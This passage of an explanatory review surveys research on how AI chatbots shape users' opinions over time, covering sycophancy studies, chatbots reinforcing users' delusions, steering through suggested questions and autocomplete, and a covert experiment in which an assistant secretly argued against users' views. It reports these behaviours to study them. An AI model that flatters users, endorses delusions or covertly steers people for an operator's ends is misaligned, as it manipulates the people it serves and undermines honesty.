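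People who read the statement changed their opinions by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.87 for those who debated with the standard chatbot and 0.93 for those who debated with the personalised one. The differences were not statistically significant. The chatbots' positions shifted more, by 1.19 points for the standard version and 1.48 for the personalised one. The average gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, and participants noticed only part of the change.

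The result fits the idea that the system changes its position more readily than the user does, but the study's design exaggerates the contrast. The researchers instructed the chatbot to start on the opposite side from the user, and a position that comes from an instruction may be easier to give up than one that comes from training. On average, the chatbot moved towards neutral and did not adopt the user's view. A chatbot that moderates its position in response to a reasonable argument also isn't necessarily sycophantic.

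*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok without assigning them an opinion. Language models, rather than people, played users with different political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts to different users.

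Longer histories with a user can make systems more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their usual queries for two weeks, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which users of the online forum Reddit had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

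Without any history, 30% to 73% of answers were sycophantic, depending on the model. Giving the models a short memory profile of a student, drawn from the two weeks of conversation, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Giving these three models the full conversations had much smaller effects, of 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the history itself.

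Memory does not always make a model agree more with its user. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of history. The increase does not always depend on knowing the user either, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations that contained nothing about the student. Jain and colleagues tested two models for mirroring of political views and found that it increased only when a model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* lists possible remedies, including systems that flag their own excessive agreement and more user control over how a model uses personal context.

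Sycophancy may come from language models giving a user's claims too much weight as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the common explanation, that models learn to seek approval because users reward answers they like, puts too much emphasis on the user. Models also revise their answers in response to other information in a conversation, including claims attributed to outside sources, and Shapira and colleagues found that the same internal components support these revisions and deference to users. Models also deferred when no approval was at stake. If this account is right, sycophancy may be hard to remove without making assistants worse at taking in what users tell them.

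### Evidence on the whole loop

For a loop to form, the system's answers must also change what the user says next. Persuasion trials show that chatbots can change opinions, but they usually measure one conversation with a set goal, and in trials of sycophantic assistants, researchers set the level of agreement in advance. The closest study of influence in both directions is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the odds of another, from either the user or the chatbot, and how quickly the effect faded.

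A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, the chatbot's messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion and raised the same odds for the user's next message by about half.

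This last result points to a gap in the model of the ideal reasoner, where the chatbot responds only to the latest opinion and keeps no record of its earlier answers. A real chatbot takes its earlier answers as input and tends to stay consistent with them, so it could keep a false idea going after the user's own interest had begun to fade. Starting a new conversation might help, unless the chatbot had already saved the idea in its notes.

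The logs do not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues tested whether one party's messages helped predict the other's, and something else, such as a worsening illness, could have affected both. The 19 people had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, mostly through a support group, so they are not typical users. The influences also faded within a few turns unless new messages renewed them, a much shorter timescale than years of everyday questions.

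Simulated users allow more controlled comparisons. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate Reddit users, based on their past posts, in 34-turn conversations with three other models. Delusion-related language increased when the imitated person had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hallucinations, and stayed level or declined for the comparison group. Adjusting the chatbot's replies to the current level of such language greatly reduced the increase. But language models readily go along with what they are told, so using one to play the user may overstate how easily real people would be influenced.

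None of these studies observed the loop in ordinary use over months. Jain and colleagues had two weeks of real conversations from students, but they generated the more agreeable advice afterwards and did not put it back into the conversations. Their study shows how a student's history can change a system's answers, but not whether those answers would have changed what the student asked next.

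## Influence through suggested questions and unrequested topics

In the conversations described so far, the user chose the subject and the system replied. Many assistants also suggest subjects. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions and topics a user considers, rather than over the answers. It matters over long periods of use because one question often leads to another, and time spent on one subject leaves less for others.

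The idea comes from research on the news media. In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues voters called most important closely matched those the news covered most. The match could not prove that the coverage came first, since editors also follow their readers' concerns. Researchers in communications and political science have built on the study for more than fifty years, according to poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026).

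A newspaper sets much the same agenda for all its readers, whereas an assistant can set a different one for each user. It can do so in several ways:

- Follow-up suggestions appear under an answer, as questions the user can tap instead of typing her own.
- Clarifying questions ask what the user wants before the assistant answers.
- Conversation starters fill the opening screen before the user has typed anything.
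- Autocomplete offers to finish a sentence or a search.
- Daily briefings arrive without any question, on topics the system has picked.

When the woman asks about evening classes, the assistant might suggest that she next ask what bookkeepers earn, or which classes are good for making friends. Both questions are harmless and could get accurate answers, but the first leads towards a new job and the second towards a hobby such as pottery.

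### Choosing how to divide the options

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, analyse how much a platform can achieve through clarifying questions alone. Their platform knows what it would gain from each of several items, such as restaurants. The user does not yet know what any of them is worth to her. A conversation goes like this:

1. The platform divides the items into groups and asks which she prefers, for example casual or fine dining.
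2. She can tell the average value of each group, but not the value of the separate items in it. She picks the group with the highest average.
3. The platform divides that group again, and they continue until she picks a group that contains a single item.

Suppose the purchasing desk would value three packaging suppliers, A, B and C, at 5, 6 and 1. The assistant offers one supplier and asks whether the desk wants it or something else.

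| First supplier offered | Its value | Average of the other two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.5 | The desk takes A |
| B | 6 | 3 | The desk takes B |
| C | 1 | 5.5 | The desk declines, then prefers B to A |

If the assistant presents A first, the desk accepts it and never considers B, the supplier it would have liked best. The assistant has said nothing false, and the desk chose the better option when asked.

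Banchio and colleagues show that their user never regrets picking one group over another. When the platform divides the group she chose, at least one part must be worth as much as the whole group was on average, and that average already beat the alternatives. But this result compares her choice only with the averages of the groups she turned down. The desk got 5 and turned down a group worth 3.5 on average, so it has no regret in this sense, even though that group contained the 6.

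By the same reasoning, she always ends up with an item worth at least the average of the full set, because the average value of what she has chosen never falls. For the desk that average is 4, so no sequence of questions could make it choose C. A platform that knows her values can get her to choose any item worth at least the average by offering it alone against all the rest.

This is weak protection if most of the options are poor. Suppose one of ten evening classes is worth 10 to the woman, one is worth 2 and the other eight are worth nothing. The average is 1.2, so the platform can get her to take the class worth 2. She would compare it with nine others that average only 1.1.

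If the assistant opens with A because its operator earns a commission on A's sales, the operator is steering the desk. Across 2,000 orders a year, the same opening could send every order to A, and the desk would lose one point of value on each. The desk might not learn from experience that this was a mistake, because it would have tried only A.

### What the platform does not know

A platform that does not know the user's values may waste its first offer. Suppose A and B each earn the platform £100 per order and C earns it £1, while the desk values A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1. A platform that knew these values would offer B first. The desk would accept, because B is worth as much to it as the average of the other two and ties in the model are settled in the platform's favour. If the platform always opens with A, the desk refuses, compares B with C and takes C, so the platform earns £1 instead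 of £100.

Banchio and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any fixed order of questions. For every such order, some combination of user values and profits leaves the platform with almost none of what it could have earned. Choosing the first offer at random works better. If the platform opens with A half the time and B half the time, its expected earnings are at least half those of an all-knowing platform, whatever the desk's values are. With n items, the best random policy guarantees at least 1/(n − 1) of what an all-knowing platform would earn, or a tenth with eleven items.

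The user's freedom to leave also restrains the platform. If she may have a good alternative elsewhere, the platform's best policy gives every item some chance of appearing and sometimes shows her a longer list. If she has no alternative and knows nothing about the items it hides, the platform can show her just the item it prefers. A purchasing department that has stopped calling other suppliers is in nearly the same position as this second user.

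In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio points out that the same kind of questioning is very helpful when the platform and the user want the same thing. He also argues that the results are relevant to calls for full transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. But in the model, the platform bears the loss from that fragility. In the example above, the predictable platform lost £99 and the desk got the supplier it valued most. Users whose interests conflict with the platform's might reasonably welcome that kind of fragility.

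The model covers one conversation with a stranger. After two years of orders, an assistant with memory could have a good idea of what the desk values, which would bring it closer to the all-knowing platform. Banchio and colleagues leave this kind of learning to future work. However, the user in their model never asks to see everything at once. If the desk asked for all three suppliers in one table, with enough detail to judge each, it would pick B.

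### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Experiments on autocomplete test a more direct form of suggestion, in which the system proposes what to write next. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

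Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some of them saw suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could add to their essays by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. That is roughly half the shift that Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues measured after a debate with a chatbot, although the topics and participants differed.

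Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions doesn't seem to explain the whole shift.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not shift. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Most of those who saw the suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced.

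*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its analysis, based partly on logs from 1,291 writing sessions, found that people who write with inline suggestions search their own memory less for ideas and spend more effort judging and extending the ideas on the screen. If so, suggestions can set a writer's agenda within a single paragraph, since a writer may reject a suggested argument and still spend the next minute thinking about it instead of something else.

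Researchers produced these effects by deliberately slanting suggestions on contested issues, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short term. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says such influence may not matter much in a banal email, and most of the woman's emails are presumably banal. A slight preference for softer or firmer wording could still affect how her manager responds to her, but these experiments did not test for effects like that.

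### Search suggestions and the results behind them

A search suggestion can matter because of the results it leads to. Epstein (2023) reported an experiment on this in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The participants were 340 Americans who knew little about the 2010 Australian election, in which Tony Abbott stood against Julia Gillard. They read a short description of each candidate, said how they would vote, and then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google.

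Three groups first had to click one of four search suggestions about one of the candidates. A positive suggestion led to results with pages favouring that candidate at the top, and a negative suggestion led to the reverse order. A fourth group saw no suggestions and went straight to biased results. The percentages below are changes in the number of people who would vote for the candidate named in the suggestions or, in the fourth group, the candidate favoured by the results.

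| Suggestions shown | Change in votes |
|---|---|
| None | +39.6% |
| Four positive | +48.9% |
| Four negative | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | −7.5% (not statistically significant) |

In the last group, the one negative suggestion attracted 45.2% of the clicks, almost as many as the three positive ones combined. Whoever decides whether to include a negative suggestion could therefore affect which results many people see.

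The experiment provides no evidence that suggestions persuade anyone by themselves. Biased results had much the same effect with or without positive suggestions, and participants could not type their own searches. Epstein concludes that suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10, but that figure adds the changes in two groups, one of which saw no suggestions. Applied to an even split, the 48.9% increase alone would give about 74 to 26. Epstein also assumes that hundreds of exposures would make the effect stronger, which is plausible for some users, but this experiment involved only one search session.

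### Prompts that widen a search

Prompts can also make people's questions more varied. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) gave 146 people up to 25 minutes with an AI search tool to research either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams. For about half of them, the tool also showed short prompts that encouraged them to check sources, ask follow-up questions, note their own thoughts or consider perspectives they had overlooked. The prompts did not recommend any particular search.

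Singh and colleagues measured how widely each person's queries ranged in meaning, on a scale where zero means every query was alike. On the music topic, the average was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without (p = 0.045). On social media, a topic participants knew better, the averages were 0.26 and 0.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other seven measures of search behaviour differed significantly, so the evidence for broader searching is weak.

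People who saw the prompts were also more confident in their final judgements. Singh and colleagues caution that this does not show that people learned more. If they did not, the added confidence may not have helped them.

### Issues in Norway's 2025 election campaign

Whether chatbots set their own political agenda seems to depend on how people phrase their questions. Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots with search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. Chatbots answering conventional queries emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news did. The main difference was that they gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the larger ones.

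The chatbots' emphasis changed significantly when a query included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology. They then focused on issues and parties specific to that query. A small survey of voters suggested that the chatbots had little effect on the campaign, because few people used them for this purpose and most of those who did asked conventional questions.

The result is reassuring about 2025 but may be less so for assistants with memory. If an assistant has stored a user's occupation and politics, an ordinary question about the election could get the kind of response that Geiß got only by adding those details. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together lead into self-reinforcing partisan selection, which resembles the feedback loops in the previous section.

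### ChatGPT Pulse and its replacement

On 25 September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which chose topics for its users every day. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said that waiting for people to ask questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". Pulse did research overnight, using a person's past chats, stored memories and feedback, and presented the results the next morning as a set of cards. Users could also connect their email and calendar. OpenAI first offered Pulse to mobile users on Pro, its most expensive personal plan, and said it hoped to make it available to everyone.

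One student who tested Pulse had been talking to ChatGPT about planning time off during a stay in Taiwan. The next day, a card suggested timing the trips to match the release of train tickets. The student called the suggestion incredibly helpful and said he would never have looked for the information.

Users could request topics for the next day, rate cards, delete their feedback or turn Pulse off. Each morning's set of cards was limited, which OpenAI presented as a way to avoid keeping people scrolling. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, topics also came from news and trends, including subjects close to those the user had already explored.

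This design could create a loop. If the woman asked a follow-up question about a card on bookkeeping, the card joined her chat history, which helped determine later cards. Every topic went through safety checks for harmful content, but those checks would pass a card on bookkeeping no matter how often the subject came up. Varied topics and direct requests from the user would weaken the loop.

OpenAI announced on 17 June 2026 that it would retire Pulse, which was still available only to Pro users, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Those users could keep using it for 14 more days. OpenAI said it had found proactive features most useful when they were personalised, focused on action and open to the user's direction. It moved daily updates into scheduled tasks, in which a user tells ChatGPT to do something at set times.

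Scheduled tasks give users more say over whether briefings arrive, but not necessarily over what they contain. On its help page, OpenAI recommends replacing Pulse with a scheduled task requesting "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails" that might be useful or interesting. The user makes this request once, and the system then picks the topics every morning. Scheduled tasks are also available to more people than Pulse was, including business customers. Neither of OpenAI's pages gives figures on whether the briefings changed what people later asked or did.

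### When people do not know what to ask

The best argument for suggestions is the one OpenAI gave for Pulse, that people may not know what to ask. Someone with a rash may not know that a new medicine could have caused it, so they may never ask. With a blank text box, people rely on their habits and on whatever they have recently read, so it isn't a neutral starting point either. Leung and Urminsky (2025) similarly argue in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's searches tend to be narrow and that broadening them helps people revise their beliefs.

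*WallM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal et al., 2026) cites several studies in which people without expertise struggled to ask chatbots useful questions. It also describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, where most of the questions users asked were suggested ones. Another study it cites found that buttons with suggested replies can make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Suggestions may therefore help people find better questions but also make them less critical of the answers.

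### Suggested questions over several months

Eltigani and colleagues also studied suggested questions, over a much longer period than the experiments above. They analysed 11 months of use of their own general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot by 96 people, most of them recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States. For nearly two months, the service sent everyone a daily question that another user had asked, 62 in all. The questions came from a list that a language model had helped to select.

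In the 24 hours after a daily question, 56% of sessions began with a tap on something the service offered, such as the answer to that question. At other times, 16% did, and the rest began with a typed question. About twice as many people used the service on days with a message. However, Eltigani and colleagues did not choose those days at random, and the messages came early in the study, when the service was still a novelty. Of 47 users they examined more closely, 33 last used the chatbot during the period of daily messages, so the messages did not keep most of them coming back.

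When follow-up suggestions were available, users chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time, perhaps because seeing them took an extra tap and a short wait. Of the suggestions they chose, 89% were among the first two of six. The order of a list may therefore matter more than the content of its later items.

Even at a rate of 4.3%, the woman would take up about 430 suggested questions over 10,000 answers, and each might lead her to ask others of her own. The WhatsApp study recorded what people tapped and typed, but not what they came to believe or did as a result. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, which used conversation starters and a daily digest to increase people's exposure to its messages, did measure opinions.

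## Evidence on opinions after weeks of chatbot use

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure the effect of a single conversation about a topic the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion over weeks of ordinary use, when people choose their own topics and the chatbot doesn't disclose its aim. They cite an incident in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about topics such as baseball. Users can easily notice something that crude, but a company could give its chatbot a subtler instruction.

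### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the new assistant. The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

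- The control group (1,106 people) used the unmodified assistant.
- The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- The overt group (632 people) used the unmodified assistant, and then had one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view on the same policy.

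Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about jobs and money. The assistant's hidden instruction was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. If someone asked how to budget after losing a job, for example, the assistant might answer and then mention basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

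### Effects on everyone and on those reached

After eight weeks, the covert group's opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. One overt conversation moved opinions about ten times as far.

| Type of persuasion | Shift towards the chatbot's side (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert mentions, whole group | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
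| Eight weeks of covert mentions, people reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

The first row is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone in the covert group, including people who never saw a mention of basic income, with everyone who used the unmodified assistant. This is the relevant figure for predicting the overall effect if a company added such an instruction. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

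The second row is a complier effect, which estimates the effect on people who received an argument because they were in the covert group. Being in that group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the opinions of people who received none did not change, the whole effect came from the other half, whose average shift was therefore about twice the average for the whole group.

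The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations with the assistant, and basic income came up in only two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest, along with conversation starters on economic and financial topics. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even neutral topic suggestions can therefore increase the number of people a hidden instruction reaches.

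The mentions were also short. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some were weak too, since the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before arguing against it.

### Whether the effect grew or faded

Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect on opinions in any week. There was also no clear upward trend, which would be expected if the mentions had added up. Velez and colleagues also used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to argue its side. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.9 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but the first group showed no sign of being more persuaded.

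Neither result rules out slow accumulation. If each of these conversations had the same lasting effect, the top third would have ended up only about 0.03 SD ahead of the bottom third, too small a gap for this experiment to detect reliably. Nearly half of the people who encountered a mention first did so in the last three weeks, so the early surveys had little effect to measure.

The effect of the covert mentions may have faded. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD when the researchers widened the window to seven days. This evidence is only suggestive, because they had not planned the comparison in advance and people who happened to discuss money that day may differ from the rest. Still, fading could explain part of the tenfold gap, because the researchers measured the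 effect of the overt conversation immediately, whereas the covert mentions could have had weeks to fade. Within the 24-hour group, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the overt conversation.

An earlier test on the same platform tracked how opinion changes faded over a longer period. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. With some participants, chosen at random, the assistant followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was about 0.03 SD and no longer detectable. Eight weeks on, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social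 media harmful, a change that lasted longer than most.

This test suggests that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when people are already discussing the subject. It also gives a rough idea of what might happen if the covert mentions of basic income continued at the same rate for 1,000 days, long enough for the woman who asks ten questions a day to receive 10,000 answers. If none of the effect faded, the 0.034 SD from the first eight weeks would grow to about 0.6 SD, more than the overt conversation achieved. If 82% of the effect carried over from each week to the next, which roughly fits the social media test, it would level off at about 0.04 SD. If 14% of each mention's effect never faded, in line with what Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months, and the rest faded at that weekly rate, the total would reach about 0.17 SD.

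The answer therefore depends heavily on how long the effects last, which the main experiment did not measure. Velez and colleagues had planned to test this with another survey four weeks after the final one, but they dropped it because the covert mentions had so little effect.

### What users noticed

The hidden instruction made the assistant slightly less popular. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The increase in suspicion was nearly four times as large as the change in opinion.

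Velez and colleagues argue that this would discourage companies from trying covert persuasion, since stronger arguments or more frequent mentions would be even easier to notice. The overt chatbot, for instance, scored 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on trying to persuade. But the negative reaction they measured was small and consisted of stated intentions. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the payments may have kept some people from leaving. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

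### A lean across many subjects

The experiment is good evidence against one version of the worry about accumulation, that a chatbot's occasional brief remarks about a political issue steadily shift users' opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from single conversations, but in their 2026 paper they argue that how often people encounter persuasion can matter more than how persuasive each encounter is, and that conversations like theirs, with a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

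A bias that affects answers on every subject, such as a slight preference for one group of sources over another, would not depend on the user raising a particular topic. Velez and colleagues did not test this kind of bias. They expect audits to find a broad political lean more easily than a lean on one issue, because a broad lean would alter more answers. They also changed only the assistant's instructions, and note that additional training can make a model more persuasive.

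Experiments on social media give some idea of how constant exposure to a general slant can affect people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use the platform more and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, so the result may be specific to X or to that period.

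*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a longer experiment, which ran from August 2024 to January 2025. Researchers paid young American adults to follow progressive-minded video creators and quizzed them on the content every two weeks. The participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. The researchers made sure that participants were attentive, whereas someone who skims an assistant's answer may barely notice a sentence about basic income. Unlike an assistant, a feed also supplies content people did not request.

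Ordinary answers from chatbots can shift opinions too, at least briefly. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports an experiment in which people read chatbot summaries of historical events. Even summaries given in response to a neutral question could influence readers' views. Summaries with a deliberately conservative framing mainly affected people who already leaned conservative. The experiment tested a single exposure, so it shows that a slant in factual answers can have an effect, but not that the effects accumulate.

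### Chatbots with moral principles

A lean could also take the form of a general moral principle. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and another that reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas on three occasions:

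1. At the start, participants judged the dilemmas alone.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it. The average participant had about 49 exchanges in total.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

Lyu and colleagues scored each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately by comparing responses to dilemmas in which a harmful act would produce a greater benefit with responses to dilemmas in which it would not. Immediately after the discussions, people who had used the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on deontology and 0.98 SD lower on utilitarianism than those who had used the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, roughly 60% and 75% of their original size. Within the groups, deontological scores had fallen significantly since the discussions, but utilitarian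 scores had not.

Lyu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people had internalised the principles. Participants may instead have remembered their conclusions about those particular dilemmas, since the last test repeated them. The study also measured how long the effect of a single chatbot session lasts, rather than the effect of weeks of use.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot or judged them alone, then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and legalising euthanasia. The chatbots had not discussed the policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They think this is because people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing prefer to leave existing policies alone. They found no corresponding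 effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

If so, a chatbot's lean on one subject can affect opinions on others, which would make its influence harder to trace. The evidence for this step is weaker because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not randomly assign moral inclinations, so something else may explain part of the link between those inclinations and the policy views. They also measured those views in the same session. In the smaller Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot changed participants' judgments of how immoral certain acts were but had only limited and inconsistent effects on how severely they wanted those acts punished. Participants found that chatbot as convincing as a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

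### Chatbots compared with web search

All these results depend on what chatbots are compared with, and for political information a natural comparison is a search engine. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and the rest searched the web. People came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, two minutes less than the others.

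Researching the topics also moved people's political views in a progressive direction, again by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a web search. The chatbots therefore had some influence compared with doing no research, but practically none beyond that of a web search. This is reassuring if the concern is that chatbots are worse than web search, though the comparison would not reveal a bias that both share.

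In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic. Neither version affected beliefs differently from the standard one, whereas other persuasion trials found large effects. One possible reason is that the persuasive version supported a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages. Participants were also trying to find out facts, which might have made them less receptive to one-sided arguments.

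Each person in these trials did the research in one sitting, so the results do not show what happens when someone relies on a chatbot for years. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people after the UK's 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had asked about politics or current affairs in the run-up. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Both findings can be true if many people ask about politics occasionally and few do so often.

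### Repeated conversations on one subject

Few studies have followed people through several conversations. One is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks with the same chatbot about the same subject, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views. Researchers could use the data to test whether a fourth conversation has less effect than a first. The data are less useful for measuring influence, because the study had no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without a chatbot. The participants were also unusually persistent, since fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

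*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of misconceptions, did include a comparison group. Some people talked with an AI system about a false belief they held, some read a textbook passage and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. The researchers questioned them again after ten days and after two months. The neutral-conversation group still believed the misconception most strongly, while the difference between the other two groups narrowed somewhat. The choice between a chatbot and a textbook may therefore matter less after two months than it seems to at first.

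Repeated use might also affect how well people form opinions without help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone immediately after these discussions, their accuracy was 15.3% lower by the fourth week than at the start. Their accuracy on items they judged before the discussions did not change significantly. The decline might therefore come from relying on the AI during a session rather than from a lasting loss of skill. The sample was small, and each test contained only a few items.

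None of these studies tracked personal choices, such as whether to leave a job. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even though the assistant was looking for chances to mention it. Anthropic's researchers found that people asked for personal guidance, unprompted, in about 6% of Claude conversations. When someone asks what to do, an assistant does not need to look for a chance to raise the subject, and its whole answer can be advice.

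## Evidence on personal advice, relationships and dependence

Several trials, lasting from five days to six weeks, have followed people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Researchers in each trial randomly assigned a condition, such as whether the chatbot agreed with people, so any reliable difference between the groups is an effect of that assignment. The papers also report many correlations, including most of the findings on heavy use.

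### Following an assistant's advice

People often say they act on what a chatbot tells them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its suggestions about their hobbies.

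Neither figure measures the chatbot's influence, because the study had no comparison group of people who had the same problems but got no advice. Someone advised to see a doctor about her knee might have gone anyway. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

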